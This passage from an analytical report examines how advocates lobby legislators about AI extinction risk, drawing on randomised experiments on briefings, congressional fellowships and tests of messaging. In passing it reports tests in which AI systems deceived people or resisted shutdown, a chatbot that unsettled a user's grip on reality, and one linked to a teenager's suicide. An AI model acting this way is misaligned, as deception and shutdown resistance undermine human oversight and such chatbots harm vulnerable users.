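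The same participant's two days illustrate the access a volunteer can get. Nobody was free at one senator's office. Another office moved its meeting earlier at short notice, so the participant had to hurry across Capitol Hill. A congresswoman from El Paso was supposed to attend but got stuck in a vote and could only look in to say hello. The participant thought the meetings had gone fairly well but found it hard to tell, since staffers are polite to everyone.

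Leahy, a guest speaker at the conference, told the volunteers about a notoriously rude staffer who had asked whether he was one of "the idiots who want China to win". He replied that it would be dumb for America to pause alone, and that the two countries should negotiate as rivals did in the Cold War. By his account, the staffer became curious. Leahy also recommended saying "multilateral agreement" instead of "treaty", because a treaty needs the Senate's approval. The participant thought "treaty" was fine for an ordinary constituent to use, partly because it fits on a sign.

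### What advocates leave behind

A half-hour meeting is easy to forget, so advocates leave a document that the staffer can use to brief the member. *AI Safety Briefing* (2026), by Alon Torres, is a four-page example addressed to Congress. The first page has the 2023 statement, alarming quotations from the heads of AI companies, and polls showing that Americans want safety rules. The second shows how quickly AI is improving, and the third lists tests in which AI systems deceived people or resisted being shut down. The last page compares AI with products that the federal government already regulates, such as aircraft, children's toys and dog food.

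Torres makes three requests. An office should ask for a classified briefing from the director of national intelligence and a policy briefing from ControlAI. The defence and homeland security departments should use their existing powers to ban the most dangerous AI capabilities. The United States should support a treaty against superintelligence, with an international body to inspect data centres and approve training runs.

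The briefings are the only item that a single office could arrange that week. No member can order the Pentagon to act, and the document contains no bill to introduce, although staffers had been asking for draft legislation since 2023. The last page also carelessly attributes an estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe to "the CEOs building these systems", although the first page correctly attributes it to Dario Amodei of Anthropic. A staffer who repeated the error to a well-informed colleague could lose confidence in the other three pages.

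### Too many researchers?

Green-Lowe thinks the shortage of money for lobbying reflects a wider mistake. In a series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he argues that American AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate and that the ratio should be reversed. He searched organisations' websites and LinkedIn in 2025 and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates. Some organisations prefer not to advertise their interest in catastrophic risk, so he kept the list of names private, which makes the count hard to check.

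His main argument is about the number of workers available. On a building site with 1,000 workers, it makes sense to employ a surveyor, because better plans help all the carpenters. With only two workers, both should put up walls. He thinks AI policy research is like surveying, because it changes nothing until an advocate takes it to someone with power. He places lobbying one step away from changing how AI companies behave, drafting bills two steps away, commenting on other people's proposals three, and general theorising four or more. He says most of the field's papers are in the last two groups.

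He supports this with examples of what offices didn't know. In December 2024, at least five were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover employees of AI developers. The following April, the director of a congressman's district office asked him for something explaining what a data centre is, which doesn't take new research.

The best reply is that lobbying may not scale like carpentry, where more workers can build more houses. Another 100 lobbyists would compete for the same few hundred staffers, each of whom has perhaps half an hour a year for the subject. If only a few dozen of those staffers matter for a given bill, the 56 advocates whom Green-Lowe counted could already visit all of them. The Center's former employee doubts that advocates crowd each other out, and notes that Foster went to more events on AI safety after touring the demonstrations. This is weak evidence,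 because Foster is only one congressman and was already interested.

Green-Lowe's own account of 2023 also suggests a shortage of people who can draft legislation. He thinks Congress was ready to act that spring, after warnings from Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman, and that the field wasted the opportunity because it had neither a concrete policy nor a network to promote one. Orpheus got dozens of meetings that spring with a mass email, but had no bill to hand over. More drafters might have helped at least as much as more advocates. Green-Lowe would probably accept part of this, since he wants perhaps 10 or 20 percent of the field to do drafting. His case against the most abstract research is stronger than his case for any particular ratio.

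### Fellows in congressional offices

A campaign can also help to place people who understand AI inside policymakers' offices, where they don't need to ask for a meeting. Congress has long accepted fellows, who are temporary staff paid by an outside organisation. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It placed 15 people at agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in the first class of its own technology fellowship. It then became the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, trains specialists and helps them find placements of one or two years.

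In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks (Bordelon, 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*). Critics feared these fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would constrain AI companies now. Open Philanthropy had ties to some of those companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2023) described the influence as covert, although Open Philanthropy had published the names and placements of its first class of fellows.

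A later Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, found that staffers funded by Open Philanthropy worked in all three Senate offices that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, had asked to investigate AI. One researcher said constant repetition had led people in Washington to assume there was a risk of extinction without first asking "Is there risk?" Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that evidence about catastrophes is always limited before they happen, and that many independent experts now shared the concern. He said his organisation did not want to hide the disagreement among experts.

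The article's own interviews suggest that the fellows' influence had limits. Congressman Ted Lieu signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but that November he said he wasn't sure AI posed such a threat. He also wondered why the groups lobbying him about catastrophe never asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. His remarks support the critics' view that the lobbying was lopsided, but they also show that an influential member could hear it and stay unconvinced. Congress later produced two long reports on AI, and according to Green-Lowe, the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in footnotes that dismissed the danger. If the fellows had captured the debate, the reports would presumably have taken extinction more seriously.

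The influence may have been greater in the executive branch. Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, played a crucial role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI.

Horizon says that it takes no policy positions, doesn't select fellows for their opinions and lets the host office direct their work. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and notes that some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still sees a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies that matter to their funder.

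Horizon's defence addresses the suspicion that fellows take orders from a donor, but it doesn't quite answer Stretton's objection. A donor who pays for experts on AI risk gives free advice on that subject to offices that might otherwise have hired an expert on something else. In the best-documented example, Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced AI chips. His office didn't respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill.

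The accusation returned in 2026 with a much larger figure. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the *New York Post* on a report by the Bull Moose Project, which claims that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion. Fellowships can account for very little of that. The grants to Horizon for which the Examiner gives amounts total $14.7 million, about a quarter of one percent of the claimed spending.

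Other groups now run their own programmes. The R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* gives staffers six weeks of discussion "through a market-oriented lens", and the Foundation for American Innovation trains conservatives. TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, lists an engineer on the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee among its *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. A staffer who hears about extinction risk from a Horizon fellow may therefore also hear a colleague argue against regulation.

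Congress accepts these offers because it employs few experts of its own. In June 2026 two House members released a draft bill on advanced AI that was almost 270 pages long, and in most offices the person who had to read it also covered several other subjects. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that he thinks outside fellowships do more good than harm, but he asked why Congress borrows experts from the technology industry when it "can just hire it itself". The Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when Congress abolished it, and a modern equivalent would cost about $100 million by one estimate. Kosar thinks few politicians want to argue for more staff because voters already think Congress has too many.

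As of October 2026, no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). Moran, a Republican with a strong interest in AI safety, was recruiting a fellow for the Congress that begins in January.

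## What have experiments on legislators found?

The experiment most similar to the extinction campaigns took place in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. Schiff and Schiff (2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*) worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of about 7,300 US state legislators and test whether stories or expert information would interest them more in AI policy.

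Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. There were three types of email, each with one version about economics and competition and another about ethics and social effects. The first type contained a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition or the growing competition between the United States and China. The second gave neutral facts with a fact sheet, and the third only described the think tank and linked to its website. All the emails invited the legislator to a webinar that December.

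Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent, compared with the plain description of the think tank. These increases are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain email, about 128 would have responded to the facts and 134 to the story. Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories worked at least as well as facts, which surprised them because governments work so hard to acquire technical expertise. Legislators of both parties also responded as well to the ethical version as to the economic one.

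In this experiment, a response meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending the webinar. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or how they voted, and in many offices the person clicking was probably a staffer. A click shows that the material arrived, but not that anyone read it or what they concluded. A legislator who follows a link about Chinese competition may decide that America should build AI faster, which is the reaction Orpheus warned about in Washington.

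Offices in better-resourced legislatures responded more, and so did offices in states with little experience of AI legislation. The second finding offers campaigners some encouragement, because it suggests that an unfamiliar subject doesn't put legislators off. But few legislatures are still so new to AI. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (March 2026) described thousands of state bills on the subject.

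Stories also did well in trials on drug policy. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials, each of 5,946 to 11,212 emails, in which researchers sent fact sheets about substance use with or without a personal story. They wrote only to legislators who had already championed the issue, so the result may not hold for legislators who have never thought about it.

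### Why researchers draw lots

Nearly half of the parliamentarians ControlAI briefed did what it asked, but that figure alone doesn't measure how much the briefing changed them. Suppose a legislature has 200 members and a campaign briefs the 100 who agree to meet. Forty of them speak out about AI, compared with ten of the others. The briefing may have caused some of that difference, but the members who agreed to meet were probably more interested in AI to begin with.

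Now suppose the campaign picks 100 of the 200 members at random and briefs them. Members who are curious, busy or ambitious, or who have a relative at Google, will be spread roughly evenly between the two groups. If 20 of the briefed members speak out and ten of the others do, the briefing probably accounts for the difference of ten percentage points.

One half could still have had a few more willing members than the other by chance. Researchers express this uncertainty as a standard error, which is five points in this example. They usually take a result seriously when it is at least about twice its standard error, as this one just is.

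The comparison is unreliable if members of the two halves talk to each other. Suppose every briefed member shares an office with an unbriefed one, and eight of the ten new supporters win over their officemates. Then 20 members speak out in the briefed half and 18 in the other. With a difference of only two points, a researcher might conclude that the briefings had failed, although they had produced 18 new supporters. Researchers call this spillover, and it is a particular problem in a legislature, where members spend much of their working life trying to persuade each other.

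### Briefings inside a state legislature

The best evidence that a briefing can change what legislators do comes from an experiment by the political scientist Adam Zelizer in an unnamed southern US state. While working as an intern for the legislature's bipartisan Veterans Caucus, he arranged to brief 76 state representatives one at a time. For each representative, he randomly chose four of the 16 veterans' bills under consideration and handed over a one-page report on each, covering the problem, the cost and the proposed change to the law. He made clear that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

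The representatives cosponsored, or publicly added their names to, 13.5 percent of the bills he had selected for their briefings and 8.1 percent of the others. The increase of about five percentage points is more than 60 percent in relative terms and more than twice its standard error. All 76 representatives accepted a meeting, so the result does not depend on who was willing to listen, but few outside groups could expect every representative to meet with them.

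One bill contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefing on it was critical. Representatives he briefed on that bill were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it. This suggests they were responding to the content, not just obliging a friendly intern. But Zelizer singled out the bill afterwards, and one bill can't support a general conclusion.

The briefings mainly influenced representatives who often cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. They had little effect on those who seldom did, even though both groups received the same information. This gives campaigns a reason to recruit sponsors from several parties, as ControlAI did for its amendment.

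The bills were also easy to like because veterans are popular in both parties. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, though powerful lobbyists did oppose the bill with the drafting error. Members served part-time with few staff, so a one-page summary gave them information they had no time to find themselves.

### When one member follows another

Zelizer repeated the briefings the following year, partly to study whether they also affected the colleagues of those briefed. Most representatives shared a suite with one or two colleagues, usually friends and always from the same party. Because he had assigned the briefings at random, he could compare representatives who had not been briefed on a bill but had an officemate who had, with those whose officemate had not been briefed either.

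Across the two years, a briefing raised a representative's own cosponsorship by 4.5 points and an officemate's by 3.5. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, therefore puts the indirect effect at about 80 percent of the direct one. The standard errors are 1.9 and 1.6 points, so the true ratio could easily be 40 percent, or above 100 percent.

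Representatives received the reports between the fifth and eighth weeks of a session that lasted about fourteen. Their support for the bills began to rise in week eight or nine, and their officemates' support began to rise in week ten or later. The delay suggests that the officemates watched what their colleagues did and then copied it, though Zelizer can't tell whether they also discussed the bills.

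ControlAI says its later supporters took less effort to win over because existing ones brought in colleagues, and Zelizer's results make that more believable. But he found the effect only for bills that reached the floor of the chamber. An officemate's briefing raised cosponsorship of those bills by 8.6 points, compared with 0.3 points for bills that died in committee. Representatives seem to look to a colleague when they will soon have to vote. They never have to vote on ControlAI's statement, so they may have less reason to follow colleagues who sign it.

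Two other studies found little influence between legislators. Rogowski and Sinclair used the random assignment of office space in Congress to test whether neighbours influence each other, and Coppock looked for influence between legislators with similar politics. Zelizer's officemates had mostly chosen each other, so friendship may matter more than proximity. A study described in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* suggests that expertise matters too. When legislators joined a new committee in the middle of a term, the colleagues who usually cosponsored bills with them began to vote with them more often on that committee's subject. The committee places were not randomly assigned, but the result supports the advice to concentrate on committee members.

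If influence mostly passes between friends, it will tend to stay within a party. Zelizer also ran a small experiment on this with a bipartisan caucus of new legislators. Each member presented one of their own bills, chosen by lot, to the group. The nine bills presented gained more support than the 16 held back, and most of the gain came from the other party. Zelizer suggests that legislators hear so little about the other party's bills that even a short presentation tells them something new.

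Axios reported that Democratic lawmakers from different states share draft AI bills and discuss industry lobbying in a private Signal group called "Frontier AI Legislators". An experiment that briefed half of that group would have a severe spillover problem, because the briefed members could share what they learned with the others.

### The same facts from a lobbyist

In the second year of the veterans' briefings, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023, *The Limits of Lobbying*) added a comparison important to outside campaigners. A disabled veteran who lobbied for veterans as a volunteer gave the same information to a different set of representatives. He had once interned in the legislature, attended caucus meetings and interviewed legislators on his own public access television show. He met 22 of the 24 representatives assigned to him, but his briefings had no detectable effect on cosponsorship.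 The estimate was a fall of 1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1.

Camp and colleagues ran three more experiments with lobbyists for colleges in a northern state with a full-time legislature. The lobbyists emailed about 200 legislators and asked them to tweet support for education funding. In 2016 and 2017 every legislator received the request and a research sheet about one of two funding programmes. In 2016, 1.4 percent tweeted support for the programme their sheet described and 2.9 percent for the other one. The figures for 2017 were 2.4 and 3.4 percent. In 2018 the president of a trade association emailed only half of the legislators, and nobody in either group tweeted.

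The college lobbyists' research sheets almost certainly didn't raise support by more than two or three points. But the sheets were sent by email, which is easy to ignore, and concerned funding requests on which the legislators may already have had a view. All four experiments also began after the bills were mostly written. Camp and colleagues think lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when they can help draft a bill or win over a committee chair. They also think lobbying may be a poor way to recruit many legislators to a coalition. ControlAI has recruited more than 100 legislators, though for its own statement and on a subject where few of them had a settled position.

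The paper also claims that the same information did work when it came from the caucus staffer. In the raw figures, representatives supported 26.7 percent of the bills the staffer had briefed them on and 16.3 percent of the bills on which they had received no briefing. But the random draw happened to give the staffer more than his share of two popular bills. Adjusting for this reduces the effect to 4.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap of about five points between the staffer and the veteran is also uncertain. The evidence that insiders can persuade legislators therefore comes mainly from the first year's briefings, which the same staffer gave in the same legislature. It is still plausible that legislators trust insiders more than advocates, because they have an obvious reason to discount facts from someone who wants their vote. If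 so, fellows in congressional offices may be more persuasive than visiting advocates with the same material.

The same paper summarises two related experiments. Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, although there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In an experiment by Grose and colleagues (2022), lobbyists spoke to legislators' staffers about an education item in a state budget. The legislators' public support for the item rose by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner, but not when they met at the capitol, presumably because dinner gave them more time and created goodwill.

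### Who gets to meet the member

Money also affects who attends a meeting. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, emailed 191 members of the US House of Representatives to ask them to meet its local supporters about a bill to ban a chemical. About a dozen supporters in each district had agreed to go, and all of them had donated to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), randomly varied how the emails described these supporters. A third of the offices received an email calling them "local campaign donors", and the rest received one calling them "local constituents".

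Of the 64 offices that heard from donors, eight (12.5 percent) offered a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127 (2.4 percent). The description made much less difference to whether an office agreed to meet at all. About 48 percent of offices agreed to see donors and 43 percent constituents, a gap small enough that it could be chance. Most constituents who got a meeting saw a junior official.

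There were few senior meetings, but Kalla and Broockman calculate that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The emails didn't name the supporters or say that they had given to that member. A member's personal friends who write large cheques presumably get even better access.

The experiment provides almost no evidence on whether the donors got what they wanted. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in the same proportion in both groups, and several of them had never answered the emails. The experiment does show how little access an ordinary request brought in 2013. CREDO Action sent at most two emails and made no phone calls, so a persistent campaigner should do better than 2.4 percent. Even so, Orpheus's dozens of meetings with assistants and correspondents look fairly typical for someone without donors to mention.

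### Telling legislators what voters think

In 2008, Butler and Nickerson polled New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. They found in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* that legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Votes affect law much more directly than clicks or cosponsorships do.

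Legislators may not seek out such results, though. In *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, Kalla (2018) ran his own experiment with state legislators and concluded that most of them do not care about learning public opinion and therefore misjudge it. The two findings are compatible, because a legislator may ignore polls in general and still act on one about their own district when someone delivers it just before a vote. ControlAI's advisers, by contrast, bring national YouGov figures to meetings, usually when no vote is imminent.

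In an experiment that Daniel Bergan published in 2009, emails from citizens made New Hampshire legislators more likely to vote for a bill on smoke-free workplaces. As in the New Mexico study, the legislators already understood the choice they faced. Citizens told them how voters felt about it and did not have to persuade them that the problem existed.

### Forty-five minutes with Brazilian mayors

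Nearly all of these studies took place in the United States. A much larger one in Brazil traced the effects of a meeting through to a change of policy. A 2016 convention in Brasília, organised by the national association of municipalities, drew 1,818 mayors. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a session on research about tax collection. The session lasted 45 minutes, the same as a ControlAI briefing. The presenter described studies showing that people are more likely to pay their taxes if the government sends them a reminder letter, and each mayor left with a printed summary.

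Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials in both the invited and uninvited municipalities whether their municipality was sending reminder letters. In the uninvited group, 32 percent were. Attending raised the chance by ten percentage points.

The researchers had to compare all the mayors they invited with all those they did not, because the mayors who chose to attend may have been keener on new ideas than those who stayed away. Fewer than four in ten invited mayors attended, so a ten-point effect on those who attended works out at about four points across everyone invited.

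A four-point effect from a single invitation, measured a year or two later, is impressive, but the conditions were close to ideal. Reminder letters are cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and a Brazilian mayor can adopt them without asking a legislature. Mayors already trusted the association, and a third of municipalities were sending the letters anyway. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that the session may have worked just by making mayors aware of the letters, or that a recommendation without any research might have worked as well.

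They ran a separate experiment on beliefs with 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors. The officials guessed how much an early childhood programme would improve children's test scores, and could then give up some of their tickets in a prize draw to learn what a real study had found. On average, they were willing to pay the equivalent of about $36. Those who saw the result moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further when the study was large. About a quarter didn't change their estimates. On average, the officials were no more receptive to findings that agreed with what they already thought than to findings that didn't.

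### How local officials saw AI in 2022 and 2023

Local US officials were changing their views on AI before most campaigns about extinction risk reached any legislators. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 percent in the first survey to 74 percent in the second. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and warnings about extinction received wide coverage the following spring.

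The survey had no comparison group, because everyone lived through the same year, so it was not an experiment. Agreeing with a survey question is also easier than cosponsoring a bill. Still, the 18-point rise is larger than the effect of any briefing in the randomised studies, and most of these officials had not met with any campaign. Republicans supported regulation less than Democrats did, but the parties disagreed more about what government should do about AI than about what AI would do.

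In the surveys, 52 percent of respondents felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Information mattered in the legislature Zelizer studied because members lacked it, so briefings about AI had ample opportunity to influence lawmakers, at least when the surveys were done. State lawmakers still seemed to lack information two years later. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), political scientist Chinnu Parinandi said that they didn't know what the public wanted on AI and knew only partly what companies wanted. He also said they were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem", which he attributed to the influence of large companies that saw AI as a source of profit.

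### Would the results hold for a warning about extinction?

None of these experiments tested a warning about extinction on legislators, but the findings on access and attention should still apply to one. Offices ration senior people's time whatever the subject, and they will probably open an email about superintelligence for much the same reasons as one about facial recognition. The findings on colleagues may apply even more strongly. A state representative can judge for herself whether a scholarship for veterans is worth $200,000, but hardly anyone in a legislature can judge whether a machine could escape human control, so members have more reason to follow a colleague who seems to have looked into it.

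The source of the information should matter more too. If legislators discount facts about veterans from a man they know and like, they will presumably discount a forecast of human extinction from a group they have never heard of, so García Martínez's habit of opening with the 2023 statement seems sensible.

It is less clear that the effects of information itself would carry over. The Brazilian officials could compare their guesses with measured results from real children, and they gave more weight to larger samples. Campaigners cannot offer legislators a trial of superintelligence, only arguments, expert opinion and tests on weaker systems, which might not persuade a mayor who changes his mind after reading a large trial. Their requests are also harder to grant. Reminder letters and help for veterans have few determined opponents, whereas a ban on superintelligence would end the plans of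 some of the richest companies in the world.

Party politics may also mean that some of these results no longer apply to AI. The Schiffs found no difference between the parties in 2021, and Zelizer chose veterans' bills because both parties liked them. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) uses a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and case studies from Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to examine how partisanship could take hold in AI policy, which at first appeared bipartisan. If it does, legislators will increasingly take their positions on AI from their party, and briefings will have less influence.

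The experimental effects are small, which is another reason for caution about the campaigns' own figures. Even successful briefings changed the actions of about 5 to 10 percent of officials. ControlAI's 48.5 percent rate is not directly comparable, because hardly anyone would have signed its statement without hearing from ControlAI, whereas representatives could find and cosponsor a veterans' bill on their own. A fairer measure would be whether briefed parliamentarians raise superintelligence in speeches and questions more than they otherwise would have.

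ControlAI could test whether its briefings change what members say in Parliament by drawing lots to decide which willing members it sees first. It holds about ten meetings a month in Britain, and no one would be turned away. It could then search Hansard to compare what briefed members and those still waiting had said. With 80 people in each group, and a tenth of them likely to raise the subject anyway, the standard error of the difference would be nearly five percentage points, so the test would detect only a large effect. The effect would also look smaller if briefed members persuaded colleagues on the waiting list.

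## Does speaking of extinction persuade or put people off?

An advocate with half an hour in a legislator's office has to decide early whether to say that AI could kill everyone. Some begin with lost jobs, harm to children, cyberattacks or biological weapons. They think legislators will find these easier to believe, and hope that laws on these problems will also reduce the risk of extinction. Others think legislators will notice that advocates who do this are holding something back.

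### The case for bluntness

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, Soares gives four reasons for talking openly about the danger. First, people are good at spotting dishonesty, and an advocate who argues at length about a problem they privately consider secondary will make arguments that don't quite add up. Second, concealment is unnecessary, because in his experience officials have responded better to frank talk about superintelligence than to talk about deepfakes. Third, the remedies for deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Fourth, there may not be time to spend many years leading people towards the subject.

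Soares tells a story about a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest suggested that future AI might help Iran work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about AI that improved itself and wiped out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years. Soares can't share all the details, and some people have told him that politicians at such dinners just say what their supporters want to hear. But the other guests had clearly misjudged how much this official was willing to discuss.

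In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares adds that listeners pick up on shame, so an advocate who raises extinction apologetically invites people to dismiss it. He suggests asking a dismissive listener what they know that the Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. One reader agreed about shame but thought it a mistake to present a belief as obvious to people who don't find it obvious. The heads of AI companies may also be poor authorities to cite, since Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in them.

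Soares and a friend disagree about why SB 1047 failed. By Soares's account, the California bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand stronger rules. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. The friend, who had helped write the bill, concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have become law. Soares noticed that Ted Cruz and JD Vance were attacking AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies, which suggested to him that politicians hadn't understood that the bill was about extinction. He thinks its modest demands made it look suspicious, because someone who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports.

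Soares admits that each of them saw these events as support for what they already believed. Cruz and Vance also had no vote on a California bill, so their remarks are weak evidence about why it failed. The friend was later surprised by how many respected people endorsed the book, but pointed out that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023.

The endorsements are better evidence than the bill because Soares has estimated how many people MIRI asked. He thinks it approached only seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is a remarkable response to a book with such a title. But legislators' offices would most need to see serving politicians speak out, and most of the politicians it asked declined to comment.

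ControlAI was similarly surprised when more than 100 British parliamentarians signed a statement containing the word "extinction". García Martínez had sometimes believed the staffers and MPs who said nobody would sign. She now asks how many people gave a piece of feedback, and wants far more evidence before she changes a message she considers essential.

However, the statement attributes the warning to experts, and ControlAI never circulated a version without the word "extinction" for comparison. A milder statement might have attracted 200 signatures, or the same 100 people might have signed it and thought less about it.

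### The test with 1,063 people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction are a poor way to mobilise the public. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk (which includes extinction and comparable permanent disasters), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

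Each person answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw a given message about three times on average. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving every message a high score. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

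Messages about jobs scored highest and those about existential risk lowest. Messages about children also did well, and more consistently than any other theme. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method can only rank messages against each other, so someone who found all 18 persuasive would still have had to call some of them the least compelling. The test is good evidence that a campaign with room for one sentence should use it on jobs or children, but it doesn't show that a sentence about extinction puts people off. Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message could greatly lower a theme's score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single message about an AI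 therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

Nobody in the test signed a petition or wrote to Congress. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to those jobs as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. So even the winning theme might produce fewer letters to legislators than one would expect from its score.

### Why extinction might be a hard message

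Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological barriers. People avoid reminders of their own death and cling harder to their existing beliefs when reminded of it, so a message like the title of the Yudkowsky–Soares book may catch their attention and then lead them to dismiss it. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes a scenario like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. Finally, they engage most easily with things they can connect to their own lives, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

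The 1983 television film *The Day After* seems to be a counterexample, since it frightened a huge audience with nuclear war, which most viewers had never experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many millions of people at the time still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

They acknowledge that they inferred these barriers from research on other subjects and have not tested them on AI. Knowing which barrier matters most would help, because each calls for a different response. A listener who recoils from the thought of death may need a gentler opening, but one who doubts that AI can improve so quickly needs evidence of how fast it has improved.

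Their data on Google searches fit the idea that people respond to harms they can picture. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered a chatbot's possible role in the suicide of a 16-year-old. Search data are volatile, though, and a surge of interest in one tragedy may not last.

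The researchers do want to reduce the risk of extinction. They hope that public anger about chatbots and children will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability for developers, all of which would also apply to more dangerous systems. They concede that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

The head of a French AI safety group found that after Anthropic's Mythos model drew governments' attention to cyberattacks, officials in ministerial meetings took that danger more seriously but showed little interest in the risk of losing control of AI. This is one person's experience, but it is evidence against the hope that legislators who start with familiar harms will go on to consider extinction on their own.

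If a campaign wants laws requiring testing and audits, harm to children could be reason enough to pass them. But a legislator who has heard only about chatbots harming teenagers has no reason to support an international halt to superintelligence, so Soares is right that campaigns for a halt have to explain what it is for.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke about the book at Harvard. He talked for about 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35, raising common objections, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's views before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both anonymous surveys.

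In the surveys, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50 percent beforehand to 70 percent afterwards. That rise exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose only from about 51 to 57 percent, and 61 percent of the audience didn't change their answer. Agreement with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent.

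People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more:

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from just two people. But the overall pattern is encouraging for campaigners, because most parliamentarians would be near the top of the table if García Martínez's estimate of how little they know about AI is right.

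The audience is only partly comparable to legislators, because everyone in it had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Those who knew little about the subject arrived with estimates about as high as everyone else's. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. The survey shows that a blunt talk can further alarm people who are already worried, but it did not reach anyone the title had put off. Forty people also answered the first survey but not the second, so the published figures would miss any who disliked the talk and left.

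Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and say that people may have felt some pressure to report a higher number after hearing the case for one. One of them was the speaker and the other was the moderator. They did not check whether the change lasted. No second audience heard a talk about jobs or bioweapons, so the survey can't show whether bluntness worked better than the alternatives.

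### On the doorstep

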